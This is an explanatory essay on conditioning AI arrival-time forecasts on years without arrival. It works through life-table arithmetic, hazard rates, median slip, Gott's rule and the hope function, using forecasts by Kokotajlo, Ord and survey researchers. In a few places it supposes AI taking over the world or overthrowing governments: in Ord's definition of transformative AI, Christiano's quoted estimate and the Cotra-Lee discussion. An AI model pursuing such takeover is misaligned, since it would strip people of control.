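# How forecasts of AI's arrival should change as years pass without it: conditional and unconditional reasoning

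## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and what "conditional" means

An AI arrival-time forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which machines first reach some defined level of ability. Researchers, forecasting sites and survey organisations publish such forecasts, usually summarised as a single year. Each year that passes without the event leaves some of the original probability on past dates, so a reader today can no longer rely on the published year as an estimate of when the event will happen.

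Life expectancy is a more familiar example of the same problem. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) puts American life expectancy at birth at 79.0 years. A 65-year-old who took that number at face value would expect to live another 14 years, but can actually expect another 19.7, to age 84.7. Both figures come from the same death rates. They differ because the average for newborns includes the roughly 16% who die before 65. An 85-year-old can expect another 6.7 years, although the figure for newborns would put their death six years in the past.

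Someone who quotes the median of an AI forecast from ten years ago makes the same mistake as the 65-year-old. The forecaster assigned some probability to advanced AI arriving within those ten years. It didn't arrive, but the old median still includes that probability.

Arias and colleagues, however, work from recorded deaths. There is no record of past arrivals of advanced AI, so every probability in an AI forecast is somebody's judgement, and using the demographer's arithmetic doesn't make that judgement any better.

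### The basic quantities

Suppose that at the start of 2017 a forecaster gave the chances below for some milestone, meaning the defined event being forecast. The numbers are invented.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end, F | Survival probability at its end, S | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2022–2026 | 18% | 28% | 72% | 20% |
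| 2027–2031 | 12% | 40% | 60% | 17% |
| 2032–2036 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 2037–2041 | 8% | 58% | 42% | 16% |
| 2042–2046 | 6% | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| 2047 or later | 21% | 85% | – | – |
| Never | 15% | – | – | – |

Cumulative probability, F(t), is the chance that the milestone has arrived by date t. Survival probability, S(t), is the chance that it hasn't arrived by then, so S(t) = 1 − F(t). The term "survival" comes from demography, where it refers to people still alive.

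The hazard is the chance that the milestone arrives within a period if it has not arrived before the period begins. It equals the chance of arrival in the period divided by the survival probability at its start. For 2022–2026 that is 18% divided by 90%, or 20%. A life table has a column for each of these quantities. One gives the number of survivors out of 100,000 births, which is S multiplied by 100,000, and another gives the probability of dying at each age, which is the hazard. Arias and colleagues calculate every other column from the probabilities of dying.

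The plain chances fall from 18% for 2022–2026 to 6% for 2042–2046, mostly because there is less probability left to assign to the later period. The hazard falls only from 20% to 14% over the same stretch. A reader who looked only at the plain chances might wrongly conclude that the forecaster expects progress to slow down and stop.

A percentile is the date at which cumulative probability reaches a given level. In this forecast, the 10th percentile is the end of 2021, and the 50th, the median, is the end of 2036. The mode is the most likely period, 2022–2026. Forecasters often quote an 80% interval, which runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. This one has no 90th percentile, because its cumulative probability never gets above 85%.

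### Mode, median and mean

In the invented forecast, the most likely period ends ten years before the median, and the chance of arrival by the end of that period is only 28%. Real forecasts often look like this because arrival can't come earlier than today but can come very late, which gives the distribution a short, steep left side and a long right tail. No single year in the tail is likely, but together those years hold a lot of probability, which makes the median later without moving the peak.

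Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord from earlier in 2026, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaked in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Split by US presidential term, the probability was 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. Ord complains that "four years", the median at the time, would suggest to almost everybody something like three to five years. He adds that academics may mean a median when they name a year, but most people take it as a deadline after which they can complain if the AI hasn't arrived.

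A "two-year timeline" can refer to the mean, median or mode of a forecaster's distribution. Koby Lewis (2026), in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, first took it for the mean, then concluded that most people probably intend the median, since the big forecasting sites and surveys define their figures that way. This is a guess, and a commenter on the post reported usually thinking of the mode, which tends to give shorter timelines. "Two years" and "four years" would both have been fair summaries of Kokotajlo's distribution, depending on the measure used.

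The mean has a worse problem, because computing it requires multiplying each date by its probability and adding the results, and "never" has no date. Substituting a very distant date doesn't help, because the mean then depends on which date one picks. If the 15% in the table's last row stood for arrival in 1,000 years, it would add 150 years to the average wait, and arrival in 10,000 years would add 1,500. The median would stay at the end of 2036 either way. As Lewis points out, any probability of "never" makes the mean infinite or undefined, depending on how one models "never".

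One solution is to use a conditional mean, which averages only over the cases where the milestone arrives. This mean is finite as long as the distribution's tail is not too heavy, but it leaves out the probability that the milestone never arrives. Two forecasters could therefore report the same conditional mean even if one puts 1% on never and the other puts 60% on it.

Demographers can use means because everybody dies, whereas an AI milestone may never arrive. Early deaths also pull the mean age at death below the median, whereas the long tail of late dates in AI forecasts pulls the mean above it. Of 100,000 newborns in the 2024 life table, 58,997 reach 80 and 43,776 reach 85, so the median age at death is about 83, some four years above the mean. For AI, medians are safer throughout, and the counterpart of life expectancy is then the remaining wait, the median time left given that the milestone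 has not yet arrived.

The probability of never matters in practice. Lewis mentions that an earlier catastrophe or an indefinite ban could prevent advanced AI from ever arriving. The term also has to cover "not within the period asked about", because questions have end dates. On *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on the prediction-pooling site Metaculus, forecasters at one point put 1.7% on dates after 25 December 2199, the latest date they could forecast. Some people put far more there, at least for demanding milestones. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss AI that could sustain itself and keep growing its own population if every human died. Cotra thinks such AI is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

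### Arrival of what?

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 about two milestones with similar definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

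Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect HLMI to bring FAOL, or something close to it. The pooled forecast, which combines the respondents' individual distributions into one, reached 50% for HLMI in 2047 and for FAOL in 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the gap. Since two wordings of almost the same event produced forecasts 69 years apart in one survey, a ten-year difference between forecasters who use different words may not reflect any disagreement about AI.

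Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a spring 2026 panel survey, gives one of the more exact ones. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. HLMI also requires physical work, such as wiring a house for less than an electrician would charge, which a system could meet the AGI definition without being able to do. Metaculus runs separate questions on a "weakly general" and a "general" AI system. In a 2026 snapshot, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the first and November 2030 for the second.

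Transformative AI is a milestone that forecasters define by its effects on the world. Ord loosely defines it as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (if its aims conflicted with people's) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountainside, which is obvious from the valley, though hikers walking into it can't agree on when they entered. This vagueness matters little for a forecast thirty years out but a good deal for one about next year.

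Some forecasters use other endpoints. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the time until a system with given abilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

Some forecasts of different milestones can still be compared. If one milestone can't happen without another, a forecaster who gives the first a higher probability of happening by any date than the second has made an error. This check doesn't work between two forecasters with different milestones, because the gap between their dates reflects differences in both definition and opinion, which can't be separated using the dates alone.

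### Two meanings of "conditional"

An unconditional forecast is the forecaster's original distribution, with no later information or added assumptions. A conditional forecast takes something as given, and people use the word "conditional" for two different things.

The figure of 84.7 years for a 65-year-old involves both. It is based on the person having reached 65, which is a fact. It is also based on the assumption that the death rates of 2024 will hold for the rest of that person's life, because Arias and colleagues built the table by applying that year's rates to an imaginary group of newborns. Nobody knows whether the rates will hold, and a new drug or pandemic would change them.

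For AI, the counterpart of having reached 65 is that the milestone has not arrived so far. Conditioning on this needs nothing beyond the original distribution. Writing T for the arrival date and s for today,

P(T ≤ t | T > s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)).

In the invented forecast, the chance of arrival in 2027–2031 was 12% as seen from 2017. If nothing has arrived by the end of 2026, that chance becomes 12% divided by 72%, the chance of no arrival by then, or about 17%. This is the hazard from the table, which is a conditional probability. A forecast can need this correction soon after it is made. The lower quartile of that Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026. If no such system has arrived by December 2026, a quarter of the forecast's probability will be on dates already past.

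Some AI forecasts rest on an assumption about how the world will go, which plays the same role as fixed death rates. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimates a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year, "absent any slowing down". Grace and colleagues told survey respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption" when answering the HLMI question, but not the FAOL question. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

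No formula applied to the forecast alone will remove an assumption of this kind. One also has to say how likely the assumption is to hold and what happens if it fails. If A is the assumption,

F(t) = P(A) × F(t | A) + P(not A) × F(t | not A).

Suppose a reader accepts Christiano's 1 in 3 if there is no serious slowdown, but thinks there is a 30% chance of one, which would lower the chance within the year to 5%. The reader's unconditional figure is then 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 25%. The 30% and the 5% are the reader's estimates, which Christiano may not share.

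The two kinds of condition also differ over time. Anyone can see whether the milestone has arrived if it is defined precisely enough, and the correction for its absence grows with each year of waiting. An assumption, by contrast, can turn out to be false. If governments imposed a long pause in 2027, a missed date from a "no slowdown" forecast would not be evidence that the forecaster had been wrong about the technology.

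### Where forecasts stood in late 2026

Forecasters in late 2026 give dates decades apart, though for different milestones. Lifland and colleagues, who have just moved their dates earlier, expect AI capable of replacing a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Mowshowitz gives that a probability somewhat below 50%. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038. Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil had a median of 2040 for full automation in a November debate with Kokotajlo, published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives 2050 for AGI, conditional on its arriving before 2100. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general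 superintelligence*, doubts that current progress leads to general superintelligence at all.

These dates affect decisions about which projects are worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to affect the world, and gives roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first. Comparing only the forecast years can also make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But when Patel asked about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference.

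## Conditioning a forecast on the years that have passed

Updating an old forecast means confirming that the milestone hasn't been reached, removing the probability assigned to the years that have passed, and finding the median of what remains. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but the first step can be harder because people now disagree about whether AGI has already arrived.

### Is the milestone still ahead?

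In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who think that AGI is here. All four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields from philosophy to machine learning, and Johnson describes their argument in an article for the university. The four academics judge machines by the kind of evidence people use to judge one another, sorted into tiers. A machine reaches the lowest tier if it can read and write at a basic level and hold a passable conversation. To reach the expert tier, it has to match olympiad gold medallists, solve problems as hard as those in a PhD across several fields, and reason soundly about practical matters. The superhuman tier above it requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best language models had already reached the expert tier, and that few humans ever get beyond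 it.

If they are right, an AGI forecast from 2020 needs no conditioning, because the event is in the past.

Most of the philosophers who commented on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, were unconvinced. Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being at all intelligent, so outputs alone can't settle the question. Daniel Story pointed out that the *Nature* comment first defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later excuses machines from tasks that need a body.

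Maudlin's objection makes no difference to a forecast as long as the milestone is defined by what machines can do. A look-up table that did every job better and more cheaply than people would count as HLMI, whether or not it was intelligent. Story's objection matters a good deal, because HLMI includes physical work and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI excludes it.

Ord, in the essay for Forethought, would set the bar for AGI somewhat higher than the *Nature* comment does, but agrees that it is already debatable whether AI has reached it. Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers climb into. The haze thickens gradually, so they can never say that they have just entered the cloud. Superintelligence is the clear air above, which they all recognise once they reach it. People therefore become unsure whether AGI has arrived just when they most want an updated forecast.

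The best remedy is to go back to the forecaster's own words. Kokotajlo's forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That bar is much higher than the one in the *Nature* comment, which compares machines with individual people, so one can accept everything Chen and his co-authors argue and still treat Kokotajlo's milestone as still in the future.

A forecast question's wording can also mislead if the forecaster read it differently from everyone else. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance on Metaculus of human-machine intelligence parity by 2040. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a history of forecasts by Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, notes that this question may resolve before AI reaches top-expert level, although Kokotajlo took it at the time to mean something close to that. If it does,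 the forecast he had in mind may still be open.

Some milestones resist checking altogether. Ord's transformative AI has to be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, and nobody can observe that directly unless it happens. In such cases the honest course is to put a probability on the milestone having been reached already. If that probability is r and today is s, then

F_new(t) = r + (1 − r) × P(T ≤ t | T > s).

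Setting r to zero gives the ordinary conditional forecast.

### The life table, for people and for AI

A life table shows how a forecast changes at every age. The rows below come from the 2024 table for the United States by Arias and colleagues, except for the last column, which can be calculated from the numbers of survivors.

| Age | Survivors out of 100,000 births | Chance of dying within the year | Mean years remaining | Median years remaining |
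|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.55% | 79.0 | 83.1 |
| 65 | 84,133 | 1.27% | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| 85 | 43,776 | 7.85% | 6.7 | 6.1 |

The median age at death for people who reach a given age is the age at which the table shows half of them still alive. Half of the 84,133 people alive at 65 is about 42,067. The table shows 43,776 alive at 85 and 40,341 at 86, so the median is about 85.5, or 20.5 years after 65.

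The yearly risk of death is six times as high at 85 as at 65. Expected remaining life therefore shrinks with age, but by less than a year for each year lived, so the expected age at death keeps rising.

People have treated AI dates similarly since at least 2011, when commenters on the forum thread *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* discussed hazard rates and calculated probabilities given that AI had not arrived by a certain year. In a current example, Ord splits Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution by US presidential term.

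| Period | Chance as seen in early 2026 | Chance of no arrival before the period starts | Hazard | Chance of "after January 2037", as seen from the start of the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 24% |
| Next term, 2029–2033 | 35% | 72% | 49% | 33% |
| Following term, 2033–2037 | 13% | 37% | 35% | 65% |
| Later or never | 24% | 24% | – | – |

The figures to the right of the 28%, 35%, 13% and 24% follow by subtraction and division, as in the invented forecast. For instance, the chance that the AI arrives in the next term is only 35% as seen from 2026, because it may well come sooner. If it hasn't arrived by the start of that term, the same beliefs give a hazard of 35% divided by 72%, or 49%.

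The last column shows the 24% divided by the remaining probability, which rises from 24% to 33% to 65%. By January 2033, Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI soon, would put nearly two-to-one odds on the wait lasting more than another four years, even if he had learned only that the AI hadn't come.

The hazards of 28% and 49% aren't quite comparable, because the forecast dates from January 2026, when the current term had only three years left. Spreading each hazard evenly over its period gives about 10% a year until 2029, 15% a year in the next term and 10% a year in the one after. The annual hazard still rises and then falls, but the rise is smaller than in the table.

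These are no longer Kokotajlo's views. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the median for this milestone had moved about a year and a half earlier by April, mainly because AI coding had progressed faster than the group expected. The table shows how one published set of beliefs would change if time passed and nothing else changed.

### Finding the new median

People usually want one updated date, and there is a short rule for finding it. Let s be today and m the new median. By definition, the chance of arrival by m, given no arrival by s, is one half:

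(F(m) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s)) = 1/2.

Multiplying out and moving F(s) to the other side gives

F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2.

The new median is the date when the old cumulative probability reaches the halfway point between its value today and 100%. Equivalently, it is the date m when the survival probability has fallen to half its present value, S(m) = S(s)/2, as in the example of the 65-year-old above. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, describes this as starting on the survival curve at the present age and following it until its height has halved.

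The invented forecast from the start of 2017 had its median at the end of 2036 and gave a 28% chance that AI would arrive by the end of 2026. If AI has not arrived by then, the new median is the date when the original forecast reaches 64%, halfway between 28% and 100%. That date is the end of 2046. The median has moved ten years later in ten years, so the forecaster still expects to wait 20 years, without having revised the original forecast.

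The first five years of waiting moved the median later by about three years, and the next five moved it by nearly seven. By the end of 2021, 10% of the probability was gone, so the new median was the date when the original forecast reaches 55%. It does so in early 2040 if the chance for 2037–2041 is spread evenly over those years.

Kokotajlo's distribution also puts 28% of its probability before January 2029, so its new median is likewise the date when its cumulative probability reaches 64%. The cumulative probability is 63% in January 2033, at the end of the next presidential term, and reaches 64% a few months later. The median in January 2026 was December 2030, so three years without AI's arrival would move it by a little over two years, to the spring of 2033.

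The rule works for other percentiles. The date by which there is a chance p of arrival is when the old cumulative probability reaches F(s) + p × (1 − F(s)). The rule can also be adjusted for doubt about whether the milestone is still ahead. For example, someone using the invented forecast at the end of 2026 might think there is a 20% chance that the milestone has already passed unrecognised. Their overall probability reaches 50% once the milestone has arrived in 37.5% of the remaining cases. The old cumulative probability is then 55%, which puts the median in early 2040, nearly seven years earlier than the end-of-2046 median without that doubt.

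If the forecaster puts a probability n on the milestone never arriving, the forecast has no median arrival date once the survival probability falls below 2n, because "never" then makes up more than half of the remaining probability. With the 15% in the invented forecast, this happens when survival drops below 30%, some time after 2046. From then on, the forecaster should think the milestone will probably never arrive, even without having changed the original forecast.

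### How far the date slips in a year

Two forecasts can lose the same share of their probability and have their medians move by quite different amounts. What matters is how the hazard today compares with the hazard at the new median:

slip in the median date per year of waiting = hazard now / hazard at the new median.

This follows from the halving rule. S(m) has to stay at half of S(s). As today moves forward, S(s) shrinks at the rate of today's hazard, and m has to move far enough for S(m) to shrink in the same proportion. If the hazard at m is twice today's, m needs to move only half as far as today does. (The hazards here are rates at an instant, which for chances of a few per cent a year are almost the same as the yearly figures.)

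| Shape of the forecast | Hazard over time | Slip in the median date per year | Change in the remaining wait per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform up to a fixed last date | Rises | Half a year | Half a year shorter |
| Constant hazard | Stays the same | One year | None |
| Power law with exponent 2 | Falls | 1.4 years | 0.4 years longer |
| Power law with exponent 1 | Falls | Two years | One year longer |
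| Power law with exponent ½ | Falls | Four years | Three years longer |

A uniform forecast spreads its probability evenly between two dates. If those dates are 2026 and 2076, the median is 2051. If AI has not arrived by 2036, the probability is spread evenly between 2036 and 2076, and the median moves to 2056. Over those ten years, the median moves five years later and the median wait falls from 25 years to 20. The wait keeps shrinking as years pass without AI, because the forecast treats arrival by 2076 as certain, which is a strong assumption.

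If the hazard is constant, the years that have passed without AI don't change the expected wait. At 5% a year, the median wait is thirteen and a half years, and it stays there until AI arrives. An expert who believes in a constant hazard can therefore say for decades that a technology is fifteen years away without being inconsistent, though people tend to laugh at such experts and the experts may deserve it.

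Under a power law, the survival probability falls in proportion to 1/t^a, where t is the time since some starting point and a is the exponent. Survival halves when t grows by a factor of 2^(1/a), so the median total time is always 2^(1/a) times the time elapsed, and each further year without AI moves the median date 2^(1/a) years later. When a is 1, that factor is 2, so the median remaining wait always equals the time already elapsed.

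Forecasts of human lifespan, by contrast, move little as years pass. The median age at death is 85.5 for a 65-year-old and 91.1 for an 85-year-old, so twenty years of survival move the median later by 5.6 years, or about 0.3 years per year survived.

Real AI forecasts don't stay in one row of the table. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution, the hazard is about 10% a year today and about 15% around the median, so the median slips by roughly two-thirds of a year per year. From 2029 on, the median falls after 2033, when the hazard is lower than the current one, so it slips by more than a year per year. If AI hasn't arrived by January 2033, the new median is the date when the original distribution reaches 81.5%, which is after January 2037. The figures by term don't give the exact date, but Ord reports that the distribution reaches 90% some time after 2050. If the hazard is steady from 2037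 until then, the median would be around 2041.

In that case the remaining wait falls from about five years in 2026 to a little over four in 2029, then rises to about eight in 2033. The original distribution implied this whole sequence, although to an outside observer the forecaster would look as if they had held firm for a few years and then lost confidence. Readers can use the rule to work out in advance how much a date should slip, and so avoid criticising a forecaster for a slip of that size.

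### The Lindy effect and Gott's argument

Lindy's Law describes cases in which the expected remaining time grows as time passes. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about comedians' careers set in Lindy's, a New York deli. The writer Nassim Taleb popularised it with the example of books: one that has been in print for forty years can be expected to stay in print for another forty. Ord separates a broad version, in which the expected remaining time grows with age, from narrow versions, in which it equals the age. Any forecast with a steadily falling hazard fits the broad version.

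The narrow versions conflict. If the mean time remaining always equals the time elapsed, the exponent is 2. If the median time remaining does, the exponent is 1 and the mean is infinite. The mean is unusable for AI forecasts anyway, so the median version is the one to consider. It gives a one in three chance that the total wait is more than three times the wait so far, a one in four chance that it is more than four times, and so on.

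The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same result from very few assumptions. When he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to have come at any point in the Wall's lifetime. There was a 50% chance that he was in the middle half of that lifetime, in which case the Wall would last for another third to three times its present age, or roughly 2.7 to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The same reasoning gives a 50% chance that more than half the lifetime is still to come, which makes the present age the median estimate of the time remaining.

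Gott's record looks good. Ord recounts that Gott gave 95% ranges for when each of the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper came out in 1993 would close. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within the predicted ranges. Of 313 world leaders in power in 1993, 94% left office within their predicted ranges, assuming the few who remained wouldn't stay past their hundredth birthdays.

In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000) gives Gott's rule little credit for correct predictions at 95% confidence, because the ranges are so wide that the outcome is likely to fall inside them. Gott predicted that the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, would last between 3.15 and 4,800 more years, and anyone could have guessed a similar range without analysis. Caves suggests examining the probability the rule assigns to very long futures instead. The rule gives *Nature*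 a one in ten chance of publishing for more than another 1,107 years and a one in twenty chance of more than 2,337.

The criticism is a good one, and a result of Ord's strengthens it. Suppose that once in every year of everyone's life, somebody predicts that the person will live as many more years as they have already lived. Exactly half of these predictions will be too low and half too high, whatever the pattern of lifespans. Yet they are terrible predictions, since by this method a ten-year-old has ten years left and an 85-year-old has another 85. Predictions using the conditional median from a life table are also too low as often as too high, but they are far more accurate. So a rule can pass a calibration test, as Gott's did, and still be a poor way to estimate any particular date.

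For AI the rule has the further trouble that someone has to choose when the clock started. Counting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, 76 years have gone by, and the median is 2102. Counting from 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, nine years have gone by and the median is 2035. Nothing in Gott's argument favours either. (Whether to count in years at all, as opposed to research effort or computing power, is a separate matter.)

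Ord stresses that the argument depends on knowing nothing else about the thing in question. A person with an arrival-time forecast claims to know more, so they should condition the forecast and not apply Gott's rule as well. Gott assumes that one observes at a random moment, which is less likely to fall at any given age within a longer lifetime, so his assumption multiplies the probability of each total duration T by 1/T. Take a forecast whose probability density falls as 1/T². Conditioning on "not yet" gives a median total wait of twice the time elapsed. Adding Gott's factor makes the density fall as 1/T³ and cuts the median to 1.4 times the time elapsed. That factor doesn't belong in the calculation, because the forecaster has been watching since the day of the forecast, not from a random moment, and has learned only that the milestone hasn't come.

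A forecaster's estimate of the hazard can fall even if the event isn't getting harder to bring about. Ord shows that someone who believes the hazard is constant, but isn't sure how high it is, will also end up with a Lindy effect, because each uneventful year shifts weight towards lower rates.

### How well people do this unaided

Most people who update an AI forecast rely on intuition about how much longer something will take given how long it has taken so far, rather than drawing up a table. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) tested how accurate this intuition is in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*.

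Two groups of undergraduates, 350 students in all, answered short written questions. One group of 208 predicted film takings, the length of poems, human lifespans, the reigns of pharaohs and the length of marriages. The other 142 predicted film running times, terms in the US House of Representatives, baking times for cakes, time spent on hold to a box office and also the length of marriages. Each student got one question on each of their group's five topics, and each question gave one of five amounts so far, chosen at random. For lifespans, the question described a man of 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96 and asked how long he would live in total.

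Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected the real distributions from records of 5,302 films, 1,000 poems, 2,150 members of Congress, 619 cake recipes and so on. They then calculated the best median prediction for each elapsed amount, assuming, as Gott did, that one comes across the case at a random moment. Unlike Gott, they used a different starting distribution for each topic.

The best prediction of a total from the amount so far depends on the shape of the distribution, as in the table of slips. Lifespans and film running times are roughly bell-shaped, so the predicted total should hardly move at first and then rise slowly as time passes. Film takings follow a power law, and the best guess for the total is about one and a half times the takings so far, so a film that has made $40 million would be expected to make $60 million. For the reigns of pharaohs and the careers of members of Congress,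 the best guess adds a fixed number of years to the time already served. The multiplying rule doesn't work for human lifespans, since it would predict that a ten-year-old girl will die at 15 and a 75-year-old man at 112.

The students' median answers followed these shapes closely. Griffiths and Tenenbaum couldn't distinguish the answers from the calculated optimum for lifespans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and terms in Congress. The answers for cake baking times were also close, although those times have an irregular distribution that fits no simple formula. A single all-purpose rule like Gott's did not fit the answers.

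The pharaohs are the most instructive case for AI. The students' predictions had the right shape, adding a roughly fixed number of years to the reign so far, but they added too many. When the researchers asked another 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years. Someone who believed that should expect any sitting pharaoh to reign for about another 12 years, while the historical record supports about six and a half. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that people may have started from modern monarchs and not adjusted far enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians. On this account, people who lack experience of a subject take the shape from something familiar and guess at the scale.

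The researchers had to drop the marriage question because 52% of the students answered that the marriage would last "forever", which left no usable median. A large probability that AI will never arrive creates the same difficulty for an AI forecast.

The study gives only limited support for relying on intuition about AI. Its good results are medians of some 25 to 40 students' answers, and a median can be excellent even when many of the individual answers are far off. No student answered the same question again with a longer elapsed time, so the experiment can't show whether one person's estimates stay consistent as the years pass, which updating an AI forecast requires. Most importantly, the students did best on things they had met many times, and no one has seen human-level AI arrive even once. If people were off by a factor of two on pharaohs' reigns, for which the researchers had data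 on 126 completed cases, there is little reason to trust their sense of what another five years without AGI implies.

### Where the comparison with demography stops

Writing out a table helps a forecaster avoid inconsistent beliefs. Someone who accepts Kokotajlo's numbers in 2026, and by 2029 has learned only that the AI hasn't arrived, can't consistently say that the chance for the next term is still 35%. But if the original 28% was a bad guess, so is the 49%.

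The later rows also depend on the numbers the forecaster probably thought about least. If Kokotajlo had put 18% on the term from 2033 to 2037 and 19% on everything later, rather than 13% and 24%, hardly anyone reading the forecast in 2026 would have noticed the difference. But the hazard for that term, which is the number people would want in 2033, would be 49% instead of 35%, because only 37% of the original probability remains by then. A reader who conditions a forecast on a long wait should ask whether the forecaster chose the tail probabilities carefully or just put the leftover probability there.

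In a demographer's life table, the death rates at 65 and 85 come from counted deaths. Ord remarks that once someone has seen such a table, which summarizes millions of lifespans, learning that one more person has reached a certain age barely changes their view of the death rates. AI forecasters have no comparable record of completed cases. Each year without the milestone therefore rules out the arrival dates in that year and is also evidence about which account of AI progress is right.

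## Shifting weight between rival hypotheses and forecasters

Most arrival-time forecasts combine several hypotheses about how AI progress works, and a year without the milestone counts most against those that made arrival that year likely. In the simplest case, there are only two hypotheses, that AI will arrive within a stated period or that it won't arrive at all. Waiting through that period is then like searching a desk for a letter that may not be there.

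### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) pose this puzzle in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. An assistant puts letters in a desk 80% of the time and elsewhere the other 20%. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. Someone looking for a letter opens the drawers one by one and has not yet found it. How likely is it now that the letter is in the desk, and that it is in the next drawer?

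Let L₀ be the starting chance that the letter is in the desk, n the number of drawers and i the number opened so far. If the letter is in the desk, the chance that the first i drawers are all empty is (n − i)/n. If it is elsewhere, they are certain to be empty. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, then gives the long-run chance L that the letter is in the desk:

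L_i = L₀ × (n − i) / (n − i × L₀).

Dividing by the number of unopened drawers gives the chance N that it is in the next one:

N_i = L₀ / (n − i × L₀).

| Empty drawers so far | Chance the letter is in the desk | Chance it is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 11% |
| 4 | 67% | 17% |
| 7 | 33% | 33% |

So the searcher is right to lose faith in the desk and to grow more hopeful about each new drawer. One student whom Falk and colleagues tested found the probabilities without algebra by imagining two extra places outside the desk, so that the letter was equally likely to be in any of ten places. After seven empty drawers, three places remain and only one is a drawer, so the chance that the letter is in the desk and the chance that it is in the next drawer are both 1 in 3.

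A searcher who starts out certain that the letter is in the desk will still be certain after finding seven drawers empty. Similarly, a forecaster who puts no probability on AI never arriving will remain certain that it will arrive, however long the wait, and can only move probability onto the remaining dates.

Hardly anyone gets this right by intuition. Falk and colleagues gave 61 Massachusetts students (36 undergraduates and 25 high-school seniors) two problems, one about the desk and one about a late-night bus that may have stopped running. Some versions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change. The long-run chance fell in 35 students' answers and the short-run chance rose in 27, but only 12 students got both directions right. Nobody gave a correct set of three numbers for either chance.

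Two-thirds of the answers wrongly held a probability constant. Some students left the chance that the letter was in the desk at 80% however many drawers turned out empty. Others kept each unopened drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points for each empty one, which gives 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers. The correct answers are 78%, 67% and 33%. Falk and colleagues think these students treated the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knows. Some statistics teaching may have contributed to the mistake, because the students had learned that past coin tosses don't affect later ones, and several applied this to the search, where each empty drawer does give information about where the letter is.

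Students did better when they saw a picture of the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked. With the picture, 18 of 54 new students solved the problem, and a later group of 109 got more than half of their answers right. But none of these 163 students could then solve the bus problem, which has the same structure. Falk and colleagues suggest that the approach didn't carry over because a bus that has stopped running has no obvious equivalent of a locked drawer. An AI that never arrives has no obvious equivalent either, so people who understand the desk problem may still reason incorrectly about AI.

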